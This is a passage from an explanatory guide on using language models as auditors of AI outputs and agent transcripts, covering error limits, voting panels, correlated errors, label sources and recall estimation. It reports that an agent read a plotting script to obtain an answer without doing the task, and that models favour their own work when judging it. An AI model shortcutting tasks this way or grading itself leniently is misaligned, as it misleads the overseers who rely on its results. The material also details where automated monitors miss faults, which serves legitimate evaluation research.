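Suppose the limit is 10%, and 100 labelled cases meet the threshold. If five verdicts are wrong, the threshold fails, because an auditor with a true error rate of 10% would make five or fewer errors about 6% of the time. With four wrong, that chance falls to about 2%, and the threshold passes. Strict limits need many labels. Even if the auditor makes no mistakes, it takes 59 accepted cases to establish a limit of 5% and 299 to establish a limit of 1%.

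The bound holds only if the new cases come from the same population as the labelled ones. If a bank rewrites its loan contracts, or the person running the audit switches to a new model, someone has to label a fresh sample. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases.

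### The price in undecided cases

Kotte also gives a formula for the smallest share of cases an auditor must leave undecided. If its error rate is *e* and the limit is *a*, with *e* above *a*, that share is (*e* − *a*) / (1 − *a*). An auditor that is wrong 24% of the time must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases to meet a limit of 10%. This minimum assumes that it abstains only on wrong verdicts, which would require perfect ranking.

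In practice, the share of cases left without a verdict can be far higher. Badshah and colleagues had small open models judge answers to factual questions, first from memory and then, if unsure, with web search results. They measured the models' confidence using token probabilities. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave a verdict on an easy dataset, TriviaQA, and a harder one, HotpotQA.

| Limit on errors | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, corrected | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, corrected |
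|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 91% | 64% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 100% | 93% | 74% | 30% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 72% |

The "corrected" columns matter because the program tries many thresholds and keeps the passing one that selects the most cases, which may have passed by luck. The proof behind the uncorrected columns covers only a threshold fixed in advance. Average error rates stayed within the limit, but an average over 100 random splits of the data doesn't show how often a single split exceeded it. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds select almost the same cases. The share of cases that a sound proof could support therefore lies between the two columns.

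With search results, Qwen3-8B was wrong on 24% of the HotpotQA answers. By Kotte's formula, it could in principle have met the 10% error limit by abstaining on about 16% of them, but it abstained on 96%. Much of that gap arises because the model's confidence scores rank its verdicts poorly. When Badshah and colleagues trained an add-on to predict the model's mistakes, the share of cases with a verdict rose from 4% to 44%, before any correction for the search.

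Some undecided cases can go to a more expensive model instead of a person. Li and colleagues had JEV judge first and sent its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per verdict. On 1,610 pairs of answers, the combination sent 31% to GPT-6 and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two new and harder sets of questions, with thresholds based on 100 labelled cases from each, it matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6, so it saved only a quarter of the cost. JEV also writes no text, so in an audit, the verdicts it reaches alone come without a reason or a citation for a reviewer to check.

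## Several auditors voting on one claim

Instead of sending doubtful verdicts to one stronger model, the person running an audit can put every claim to several auditors and take the majority verdict. CAISI averages the scores of three reviewers for a similar reason. The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, and it has two premises:

1. Each auditor is right more often than not.
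2. The auditors' errors are independent, so learning that one auditor has misjudged a claim tells you nothing about the others.

If auditors make their errors independently, are each right more than half the time, and are about equally accurate, a majority vote is right more often than any one of them, and a larger panel does better still. Five such auditors that are each right 80% of the time would give a correct majority 94% of the time.

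When auditors are not equally accurate, a majority vote can be less reliable than the best auditor alone. For example, if three independent auditors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. In practice, though, most problems come from assuming that the auditors are independent.

### What correlation does to a majority

Some claims are easy for every auditor, and others mislead nearly all of them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes this with a *beta-binomial model*, in which each claim has its own chance *q* that an auditor will judge it correctly. The auditors vote independently once *q* is fixed, but *q* varies from claim to claim around their overall accuracy *p*, and the correlation *ρ* expresses how much. At *ρ* = 0, *q* is the same for every claim. As *ρ* approaches 1, *q* is nearly always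 close to 0 or 1, so the auditors are right together or wrong together.

The chance that exactly *k* out of *K* auditors are right is

```
P(k) = C(K, k) × B(k + α, K − k + β) / B(α, β)

α = p × s,   β = (1 − p) × s,   s = 1/ρ − 1
```

C(K, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* auditors out of *K*, and B is the beta function, which most statistical software can calculate. With an accuracy of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, *s* is 1, *α* is 0.8 and *β* is 0.2. The table shows the result for five auditors.

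| Auditors that are right | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 5.9% |
| Majority right | 94% | 82% |

When their errors are correlated, five auditors are barely more accurate than one, and even an unlimited number would reach only 83% accuracy. Unanimity is also much weaker evidence that the verdict is right. If there are only two possible verdicts, a unanimous panel of five is wrong about 0.1% of the time when errors are independent and about 9% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

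Yang and colleagues measured even higher correlations. They asked the same model several times which of two answers was better, with some randomness in its output. On a difficult set of 419 pairs, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The first premise also fails for that model, because it is wrong more often than right. Five independent voters with the same single-vote accuracy would have been right only 43% of the time.

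For panels made up of one model repeated, the prediction that assumed independent votes missed the actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 percentage points. The beta-binomial prediction, which allowed for correlated votes, missed by a median of less than one point. This slightly overstates how well the beta-binomial prediction works, because the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes, but it still shows that shared errors account for nearly all of the gap between the independence prediction and the actual accuracy.

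### Different companies, similar mistakes

The weakest kind of panel is one model asked five times. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a more promising panel of nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models decided whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to what an auditor does. The reference label for each pair was the majority answer of 100 people.

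The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by a standard formula the nine-model panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes, or 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39). The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern for 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, where the majority vote scored 84.3% and the best model 90.5%. Identifying the best model, however, requires labelled cases.

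Some of the shared errors may come from a shared convention. When all nine of Kohli's models disagreed with the human majority, about half of the wrong answers were "contradiction", so the models may apply that label more freely than people do. This can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Choosing models from different companies did not reliably make their errors less similar. Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, even when their makers differ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used probes to read 15 open models' judgements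 from their activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

Similar training data is one likely cause of shared errors, because models that learned from the same texts will have many of the same gaps. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) changed a number in each of a set of claims and had three small models judge the claims from memory. All three models accepted the same 15.9% of the false claims that GPT-4o detected, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. When the models were given the relevant Wikipedia evidence, they never all accepted a false claim. This is encouraging for audits, where the auditors have a record to read, but the test was easy because the evidence directly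 contradicted each altered number. On scientific claims, giving the models the source also removed the unanimous errors (10 out of 190), though their remaining errors were somewhat correlated.

Auditors can also make the same error because they all read the same misleading passage in the record. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models could answer unaided and added a passage pointing to a particular wrong answer. When the passage was false, the models switched to that answer 75% of the time on average. When it was true but applied to a different situation, they switched 29% of the time, although one model that switched much more often than the others raised that average. Suppose a claim says that a guest called Novak left on 7 March, but the hotel's register lists two Novaks and only the other one left that day. Five auditors could all cite the wrong man's line and vote unanimously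 that the claim is true.

A split vote is still a useful warning. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the pairs where all nine models agreed and on 63% of the rest, so a reviewer with little time should start with the disagreements. But reviewing only those would miss the unanimous errors. In Zhou and Lin's test, the panel's majority accepted 43% of the claims with altered numbers. Checking the evidence whenever the models disagreed reduced this to 20%, and all the remaining errors were unanimous. High confidence doesn't rule out shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models repeated 82 of 83 errors that JEV had made with high confidence.

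### Requiring two auditors to agree

A panel doesn't have to follow the majority. It can require two auditors to report a fault before it counts, which reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models make the same error, and it works equally well for two auditors raising the same flag. If they flag a case with probabilities *a* and *b*, the chance that both do is

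```
a × b + ρ × √( a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) )
```

Suppose two auditors each catch 80% of faults and wrongly flag 10% of sound cases.

| Rule | Independent: faults caught | Independent: false alarms | Correlation of 0.5: faults caught | Correlation of 0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Both must flag | 64% | 1% | 72% | 5.5% |
| Either may flag | 96% | 19% | 88% | 14.5% |

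Correlation brings both rules closer to the single auditor, so a second auditor changes less, for better and for worse.

GauntletScore, Hobbs and Hinson's commercial system, includes a rule of this kind. Two inexpensive models, Readers A and B, judge every claim. Reader C, a general-purpose frontier model, joins them unless both find the claim supported with high confidence. The program combines their answers as follows:

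1. It starts at even odds that the claim is supported.
2. Each answer multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable that answer would be if the claim were supported than if it were not. A ratio of 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1, or 75%.
3. The program caps each ratio, so that one very confident answer can't settle the matter, and counts evidence from the same origin only once.
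4. A contradiction counts only if two readers report it. If the readers disagree, a weighted vote decides.

The company keeps the caps and weights secret. On LLM-AggreFact, GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 1.66 points higher than Reader A's and 2.17 points higher than Reader B's. On the sample of claims that Reader C also judged alone, GauntletScore was only 0.37 points ahead of Reader C, with an error range of −0.66 to +1.37. So there is no good evidence that the panel is more accurate than Reader C, its strongest member. The panel also doesn't save many calls to Reader C, which was needed on about four claims in five.

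The readers do make different kinds of error, as the results on the same sample show.

| System | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 67.8% | 10.5% |
| Reader B | 66.6% | 11.0% |
| Reader C | 79.5% | 20.3% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% |

Hobbs and Hinson attribute the difference between GauntletScore and Reader C to the agreement rule. At these rates, in a set of 1,000 claims with 50 unsupported ones, Reader C would catch about 40 of the unsupported claims and raise about 193 false alarms, while GauntletScore would catch about 39 and raise about 166. Missing one more unsupported claim to avoid 27 false alarms makes sense if an expert has to read every flag, but not if a missed fault could hurt a patient.

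### A larger model, more votes or more roles

A panel costs several times as much as one auditor, and that money could instead pay for a larger model. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* compares these options on 300 real-world claims. Every auditor received the same passages, including the evidence human fact-checkers had collected, and none could search for more.

The study also tested a "Tribunal", in which models play different roles. Two proposers offer quotations for or against the claim, and code checks that the quotations are real. A reviewer then decides what each quotation establishes, without seeing what the proposer concluded from it. Code derives the verdict from the findings that remain, and the Tribunal abstains if there are none.

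| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one reading | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one reading, replaced by the Tribunal's verdict if it reaches one | 195 | about 21,000 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one reading | 156 | 3,824 |
| Gemma 4 31B, one reading | 157 | 3,909 |

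Voting improved accuracy by 3.3 percentage points (margin of error 0.3 to 6.7) but used five times as many tokens. The Tribunal did about as well when its abstentions were replaced with the verdicts from the single reading. It did worse without those replacements, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims.

The larger models scored poorly partly because of the convention used to label the claims. One claim named two men and gave their sentence for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B model answered "supported", which matched the reference label. The 27B model answered that there was not enough information, which was right under a strict test of support. It gave that answer on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B model. The researchers had also developed the prompt with the 9B model and ran every model with reasoning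 switched off, so the poor scores don't show that larger models are worse at reading evidence.

Mixing model families again failed to produce independent errors. Qwen 27B and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them. Their errors were more alike than those of the two Qwen models. Replacing Qwen 27B with Gemma as the reviewer did not make the Tribunal's verdicts more independent of Qwen's own.

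Extra roles can introduce an error that a single reading avoids. In a second test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one passage mentioned "a prank website called React 365". With the 9B model in every role, both proposers quoted this passage as a refutation, the reviewer agreed, and the Tribunal declared the claim refuted. The 9B model gave no definite verdict when it read the same passages once.

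### Auditors that favour their own family

When an auditor and the audited system are the same model, the auditor may judge the work too kindly, a tendency known as *self-preference*. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* by having twelve models judge whether solutions to programming problems would pass particular tests. The researchers already knew the results. GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code about 20 times as often when it had written the code as when an unrelated model had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

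The figure for GPT-5 looks worse than it is because it compares rare errors, and GPT-5 was right on 97% of all its verdicts. The figure may also reflect blind spots more than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem will write a faulty solution and may then overlook the fault for the same reason. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the twelve models showed a statistically significant preference for their own work. Letting a model audit itself is risky under either explanation, because a blind spot also makes it miss faults.

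The preference extends to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four older open families compare pairs of answers. Because one family's answers might actually be better, they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges from that family gave them 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges did. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, since judges could predict text from their own family much more easily.

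In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of the bias. A detailed marking scheme may work better. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna followed one and scored Claude Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher than its own. However, the test included only one model per family, so it can't rule out the bias in general.

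Mixing providers helps more against self-preference than against shared errors, because a model that favours its own work has only one vote. In a test by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, and was at least as accurate as each member. Including good judges mattered more than having a variety of families. Leaving the audited system's own family off the panel is also a simple precaution.

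Variety among models can also reduce shared errors a little if it is measured instead of inferred from company names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested panels selected by an estimate of how differently their members produce answers. Those panels gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks, by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions. On the benchmark with the largest reduction, they also gave slightly fewer correct answers, because more votes ended without a majority.

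## Measuring how reliable an auditor is

Recall and false alarm rates come from comparing an auditor's verdicts with *reference labels*, the answers that count as correct in a test. If some labels are wrong, or the test cases are easier than those in actual use, the measured rates will be wrong too. Whether they are too high or too low depends largely on where the labels came from.

### Four sources of labels

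| Source | How the tester learns the correct verdict | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | People read the record and judge the claim | People overlook faults, so misses go uncounted and some correct flags count as false alarms |
| Planted errors | The tester inserts the fault | The faults may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Official register | A publisher or authority has recorded the fact | Missing or outdated entries produce wrong labels |
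| Fixed rules | A program applies written rules | Harm that no rule describes counts as a sound case |

Shah and colleagues took their labels for internet standards from a register, Verma planted errors in legal citations, and *Claw-Eval* used fixed rules.

Human graders can miss many defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) is by a different group from those behind LongRCA Bench and the study of medical answers. In it, two annotators independently read 80 conversations between an AI ordering agent and simulated customers. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight in common. Nearly all the disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If their misses were unrelated, the first caught an estimated 89% of the defective conversations (eight of the second's nine) and the second 53% (eight of the first's 15). These estimates are generous,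 because both annotators will tend to miss a defect that is hard to see.

Some testers have language models draft the labels. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, had six models make 1,248 decisions about citations. A person reviewed them all and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed. GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 were among both these six models and the eight auditors under test. Each ranked first on one of the two questions, though Opus's lead was within the margin of error. Leung and colleagues argue that the overlap doesn't drive their findings. It may still have helped those two models, since a reviewer has little reason to doubt a unanimous verdict.

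### The validation procedure in the 2026 guide

Dubois and colleagues recommend a procedure for checking an auditor before anyone relies on it:

1. Run the auditor, then choose the cases for people to label by *stratified sampling*. This means dividing the logs into groups and taking some from each, so that the sample covers passed and failed tasks, confident and doubtful verdicts, and every label the auditor can give.
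2. Include cases that the auditor did not flag, because recall depends on them.
3. Keep the graders blind, so that they don't know the auditor's verdict or the result the researchers hope for. One careful grader is enough for an objective question, such as whether a tool call succeeded. A subjective one needs several.
4. Compare the auditor's verdicts with the labels, using measures that suit the type of answer.
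5. Repeat the whole validation after any change of model, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

The guide's worked example is an auditor that detects when agents refuse a task. A researcher labelled 400 logs, and the auditor scored an F1 of 0.998 on whether the agent had refused. It also chose correctly among four labels ("no refusal" and three types of refusal) in 99.0% of cases. The researcher then used the remaining errors to rewrite one definition and ran the auditor on the same logs again. This is a sensible way to improve an auditor, but the second run is no longer an independent test because the definition was revised using those logs.

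The guide gives no rule for how many cases to label. The researcher in the example used a quarter of the data, and Dubois and colleagues list the right sample size as an open question.

### Four faults in AI benchmarks

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, applied much of this procedure to a harder problem. They looked for faults in the benchmarks themselves, using transcripts of agents attempting the tasks:

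- **Leaked answers:** the agent can find the solution without doing the task.
- **Tool failure:** the agent fails because a tool or the test environment is broken.
- **Guessing:** the agent has a realistic chance of passing by guessing.
- **Ambiguous answer format:** a correct answer can fail because the task didn't specify its form.

In one case of a leaked answer, an agent had to run three scripts and report the label of the orange line in the resulting chart. It opened the plotting script, which contained the label, and never ran any of the three scripts.

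People graded each transcript 0 if it showed no evidence of the fault, 1 if the evidence was ambiguous, 2 if the fault was clear but didn't seem to affect the benchmark's validity, and 3 if the fault was clear and changed how often agents passed. Scores of 2 and 3 counted as faults. The two auditors, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used the same scale.

The test set had 742 graded transcripts, counted separately for each fault. The table gives the auditors' recall, with its 95% range in brackets, and their false alarm rate.

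| Fault | Confirmed cases | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 62 | 70% (58–84) | 16% | 42% (33–53) | 5% |
| Ambiguous format | 20 | 25% (13–51) | 3% | 45% (27–70) | 11% |
| Guessing | 19 | 93% (80–100) | 14% | 44% (29–64) | 6% |
| Tool failure | 10 | 74% (42–100) | 11% | 17% (0–46) | 8% |

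Recall ranged from 17% to 93% across the two models and four types of fault, so no single figure describes how well either model detects faults. GPT-5.4 had higher recall on three types and Claude on the fourth. On tool failures, Claude flagged 17% of the faulty transcripts and 8% of the sound ones, which is hardly better than flagging at random.

Many errors came from a lack of context about how a benchmark was supposed to work. CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, deliberately leaves out software packages that the agent must install. GPT-5.4 often reported the missing packages as a tool failure, while Claude correctly treated them as part of the task. On a customer-service benchmark, GPT-5.4 misclassified a routine exchange of an order number as a leak and gave it the highest severity score. The transcripts used to develop the auditors contained no conversations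 of this kind, so a new type of record, like a new model, can require fresh validation.

### Why the sample needs correcting

Faults are rare, so a random sample would have contained very few. Mohl and colleagues therefore aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. This finds more faults for the same effort, but the sample heavily overrepresents flagged transcripts, which makes the auditor look better at finding faults than it is.

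Suppose an auditor flags 50 of 500 transcripts, and people grade 25 of the flagged ones and 25 of the rest. Each graded transcript stands for two if it was flagged and 18 if it wasn't. If the graders find 15 faults in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, the auditor seems to have caught 15 of 16, or 94%. Weighting the counts to represent all 500 transcripts gives 30 faults caught and 18 missed, so the estimated recall is about 63%.

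GPT-5.4 caught 14 of the 20 confirmed cases of ambiguous format in the graded sample, or 70%, but the correction lowered its recall to 25%. The correction also makes the estimate sensitive to a single grade. If the graders in the example had found a second fault among the unflagged transcripts, the estimate would have dropped from 63% to 45%.

### Why 100 confirmed faults

Only faulty cases provide information about recall. With *n* confirmed faults in a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly

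```
1.96 × √( recall × (1 − recall) / n )
```

If the true recall is 85%, the margin of error is 22 percentage points either way with ten transcripts that have the fault, 16 points with 20, and seven with 100. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100, for which they quote a slightly wider margin of 8.5 points. If one transcript in ten has the fault, finding 100 by random sampling means grading about 1,000 transcripts. The team oversampled flagged transcripts but still found fewer than 100 for each of the four faults, which is why the ranges in the table are so wide.

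The people who graded the test set could see the auditors' output, which was another departure from the guide. Graders may accept a confident flag too easily, and they may not look closely when the auditors found nothing. Both errors would make recall look higher than it is. But some faults were so hard to spot that the graders might have missed them without the auditors' help, so blind grading could have produced worse labels.

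The development transcripts offer a rough check on whether the auditors' output swayed the graders, because people graded those transcripts without seeing it. GPT-5.4's recall for leaked answers was 53% on the development transcripts and 70% on the test set, a rise that would be expected if the output had swayed the test-set graders. But Claude's recall was lower on the test set for all four faults. The two sets came from partly different benchmarks, so the comparison is inconclusive. An experiment could resolve the question by having one group grade blind and another grade the same transcripts with the auditors' output.

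### From flags to a fault rate

GPT-5.4 detects leaked answers with a recall of 70% and a specificity of 84%. If 100 of 1,000 transcripts have a leaked answer, at these rates it would flag 70 of them, along with 144 of the 900 sound transcripts. Only about a third of the 214 flags would be right. Reporting the flag rate of 21.4% as the fault rate would give more than double the true figure of 10%.

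A formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening recovers the true rate, or *prevalence*:

```
prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

           = (0.214 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.84 − 1)
           = 0.054 / 0.54
           = 0.10
```

The numerator removes the 16% of transcripts that the auditor would flag even if none had a fault. The denominator accounts for the flag rate rising by only 0.54 points with each extra percentage point of prevalence, because the auditor flags 70% of faulty transcripts and 16% of sound ones.

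The formula gives the right answer only if the error rates are right. Across Mohl and colleagues' 95% range for specificity, 82% to 86%, the estimate rises from 6.5% to 13.2%. Across the range for recall, 58% to 84%, it falls from 12.9% to 7.9%.

Error rates can also differ between collections. The auditors marked nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench as a potential leak, because agents on that benchmark are supposed to look for information they shouldn't have. If GPT-5.4 flagged 95% of such a set, the formula with the average error rates would give a prevalence of 146%, which is impossible. A smaller change in specificity would be harder to notice, because the wrong estimate would look plausible.

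A correction also cannot fix an auditor that barely distinguishes faulty from sound cases. For Claude on tool failures, the correction divides by 0.17 + 0.92 − 1, or 0.09, so an error of one point in the flag rate becomes an error of 11 points in the estimate. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a similar limit for scores. Correcting a cheap model's ratings to match those of a stronger one removed the cheap model's consistent upward bias. But its verbosity ratings carried almost no information about the stronger model's, and no correction could add that information.

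### When an auditor finds nothing

An audit with no flags can be good evidence that faults are rare if the auditor's recall is known. Suppose an auditor catches half of all faults and a person checks every flag. If 5% of transcripts were faulty, each would have a 2.5% chance of producing a confirmed flag, and the chance of seeing none in 119 transcripts would be just under 5%. Mohl and colleagues therefore suggest auditing about 120 transcripts to rule out a fault rate of 5% or more. But if the auditor caught only one fault in ten, the chance of seeing none at the same fault rate would be 55%.

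Zhang and colleagues report a case where the lack of a flag was very weak evidence that a conversation had no faults. An automatic check, called a *gate*, passed or failed each conversation with an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent was in commercial use, but a program played the customers in the study. The gate caught two of the nine recurring faults that people found in one batch. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged none.

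How the company had connected the parts explains most of this. A language model scored each conversation on whether the agent understood the customer, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its replies. It could also write a note about a suspected bug. The gate never used these scores or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or failed a hard-coded check.

The model wrote notes on 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of the notes described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order. It had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of the 114 under the brand's tone. In one type of scenario, a customer mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart but still asks to confirm the order. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy first. If the agent failed to do so, the model's only suitable label was again the brand's tone.

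The "one in five" in the title is therefore a poor measure of how well a language model reads transcripts, as Zhang and colleagues largely accept. They sorted the notes by keyword and don't report how many matched a confirmed defect, so the model's own recall is unknown. The result is still a good reason to test the output that people will act on, and to keep the auditor's notes so that someone can check at which step a fault was dropped.

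The prevalence formula doesn't give a useful estimate for the 100 conversations. People had confirmed 23 defects, but with a flag rate of zero, the formula gives a prevalence of zero if specificity is perfect and a negative prevalence if it is any lower.

### Planted errors and real ones

When real faults are rare, a tester can plant as many errors as needed and know the correct verdict for each. However, an auditor that finds planted errors may still miss real ones.

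Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested the same auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, on both kinds of error. The real errors were in short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. Dong kept 110 functions that passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed a hidden set. The auditor flagged 10.7% of them in a single reading. When Dong counted a function as flagged if the auditor objected to it in any of eight readings, the auditor flagged 30.0% of the faulty functions and 16.0% of the functions that passed every test.

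To plant errors, Dong took correct scientific programs and wrote the same false result into the report, the results file and the log. The false value was off by 5% or by a factor of 1,000. After four readings, the auditor had flagged 23 of the 25 planted errors, 21 of them for a sound reason. It usually worked out the answer from the code, and in one case found that a quantity reported as 1,000 should be 1.

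These tests differ in more than the origin of the errors. Haiku's faulty functions had already passed one set of tests, so the easy bugs were gone. Some of the remaining bugs may have been impossible to find by reading. Two models judged that, for 44 of the 57 functions that three families of auditor had all accepted, the task description did not specify what the hidden tests required. On longer scientific programs with real errors, the auditor found faults much more often. It flagged 72.8% of faulty programs after eight readings, but also 36.0% of correct ones.

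The studies Dong reviews also broadly show that models find planted errors more often than real ones. In a 2025 test on scientific manuscripts, no model found more than 21.1% of the errors serious enough for a published correction. In another test, the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code. A third study planted flaws in statistical analyses, and the models caught nearly all of them but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. The studies used different models and tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Planted errors are probably easier to find because they usually contradict something else in the record, while real errors are ones the author has already missed.

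An attempt to plant a fault can also fail. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents access to the answers, the agents often ignored them and did the task honestly, sometimes failing it, so the transcripts contained no sign of a leak. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answers, the auditors nearly always noticed, but real agents don't reveal leaks so openly. Mohl and colleagues used these transcripts only to develop their auditors and left them out of the reported scores.

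The unedited cases need checking too. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of the 74 scientific reports that were meant to be sound, a false alarm rate of 16%. Dong read the flags and found that eight identified real mistakes made while building the test, such as a wrong unit label. Without those eight reports, the rate falls to about 6%. Leung and colleagues edited about 60% of the claims in their test, yet only 18.4% of the 624 citations were labeled "supported", so more than half of the claims they left alone must also have lacked support.

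### Programs and models on the same faults

Dong also compared the auditor with ordinary programs. One checked whether each number in a report matched its source, and another tested tables of scientific data against their documentation.

| Test | Program | Model | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that disagree with their own results or log | 49 of 49 | not tested alone | not applicable |
| False results written consistently everywhere | 0 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
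| Data tables with a planted fault | 92 of 140 | 65 of 140 | 112 of 140 |
| Sound reports flagged | 0 of 74 | 12 of 74 | 12 of 74 |
| Sound data tables flagged | 0 of 140 | 4 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The first program can't detect a false result that every file repeats, because it checks only that the files agree. In the data tables, the model detected mixed units and swapped columns that the other program had missed. For example, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differ by as much as 135 picometres. But it missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 in which Dong had shuffled the column of values to be predicted. Finding those faults requires comparing many rows, which a program does easily.

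The combination worked well because the two methods failed on different faults. But all the files were small and all the faults in these two tests were planted, so both methods may do worse on real research.

### Clear questions get better answers

*RuVerBench* tests whether models can judge if an agent's work meets a single written requirement. Peng, Qi and colleagues built it in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) from 1,615 checks on research reports and 843 on coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,000 tokens. Two groups independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest.

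| Material | Best model | Balanced accuracy | Human annotators, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 94.5% |
| Coding transcripts | GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 90.5% |

The best models did about as well as the annotators, even though the annotators had an advantage because the final labels were revised from their own. GPT-5.4 did much worse on benchmark faults, where the average of its recall and specificity was 77% for leaked answers and 61% for ambiguous formats. A likely reason for the difference is that Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original requirements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and most of the rest concern something definite, such as whether an agent revealed its hidden instructions. Real audits include vaguer questions, so these scores are probably a best case.

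Small changes to the method had large effects on scores. Peng and colleagues tried a stricter prompt, which required explicit and complete evidence, on a fifth of the data. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the coding transcripts by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A new prompt therefore needs validating as much as a new model does. Asking about four or five requirements at once also lowered every tested model's score on the coding transcripts, often by ten points or more, so it is safer to ask about one at a time.

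### One score can hide opposite biases

Two auditors with nearly the same score can make opposite mistakes. Leung and colleagues tested how well auditors judge whether a cited web page supports a claim, and scored each auditor by its F1 for the "supported" verdict. The counts of accepted citations below are calculated from their published rates.

| Auditor | F1 | Supported citations rejected | Unsupported citations accepted |
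|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 21 of 115 (18%) | about 71 of 509 (14%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 54 of 115 (47%) | about 12 of 509 (2%) |

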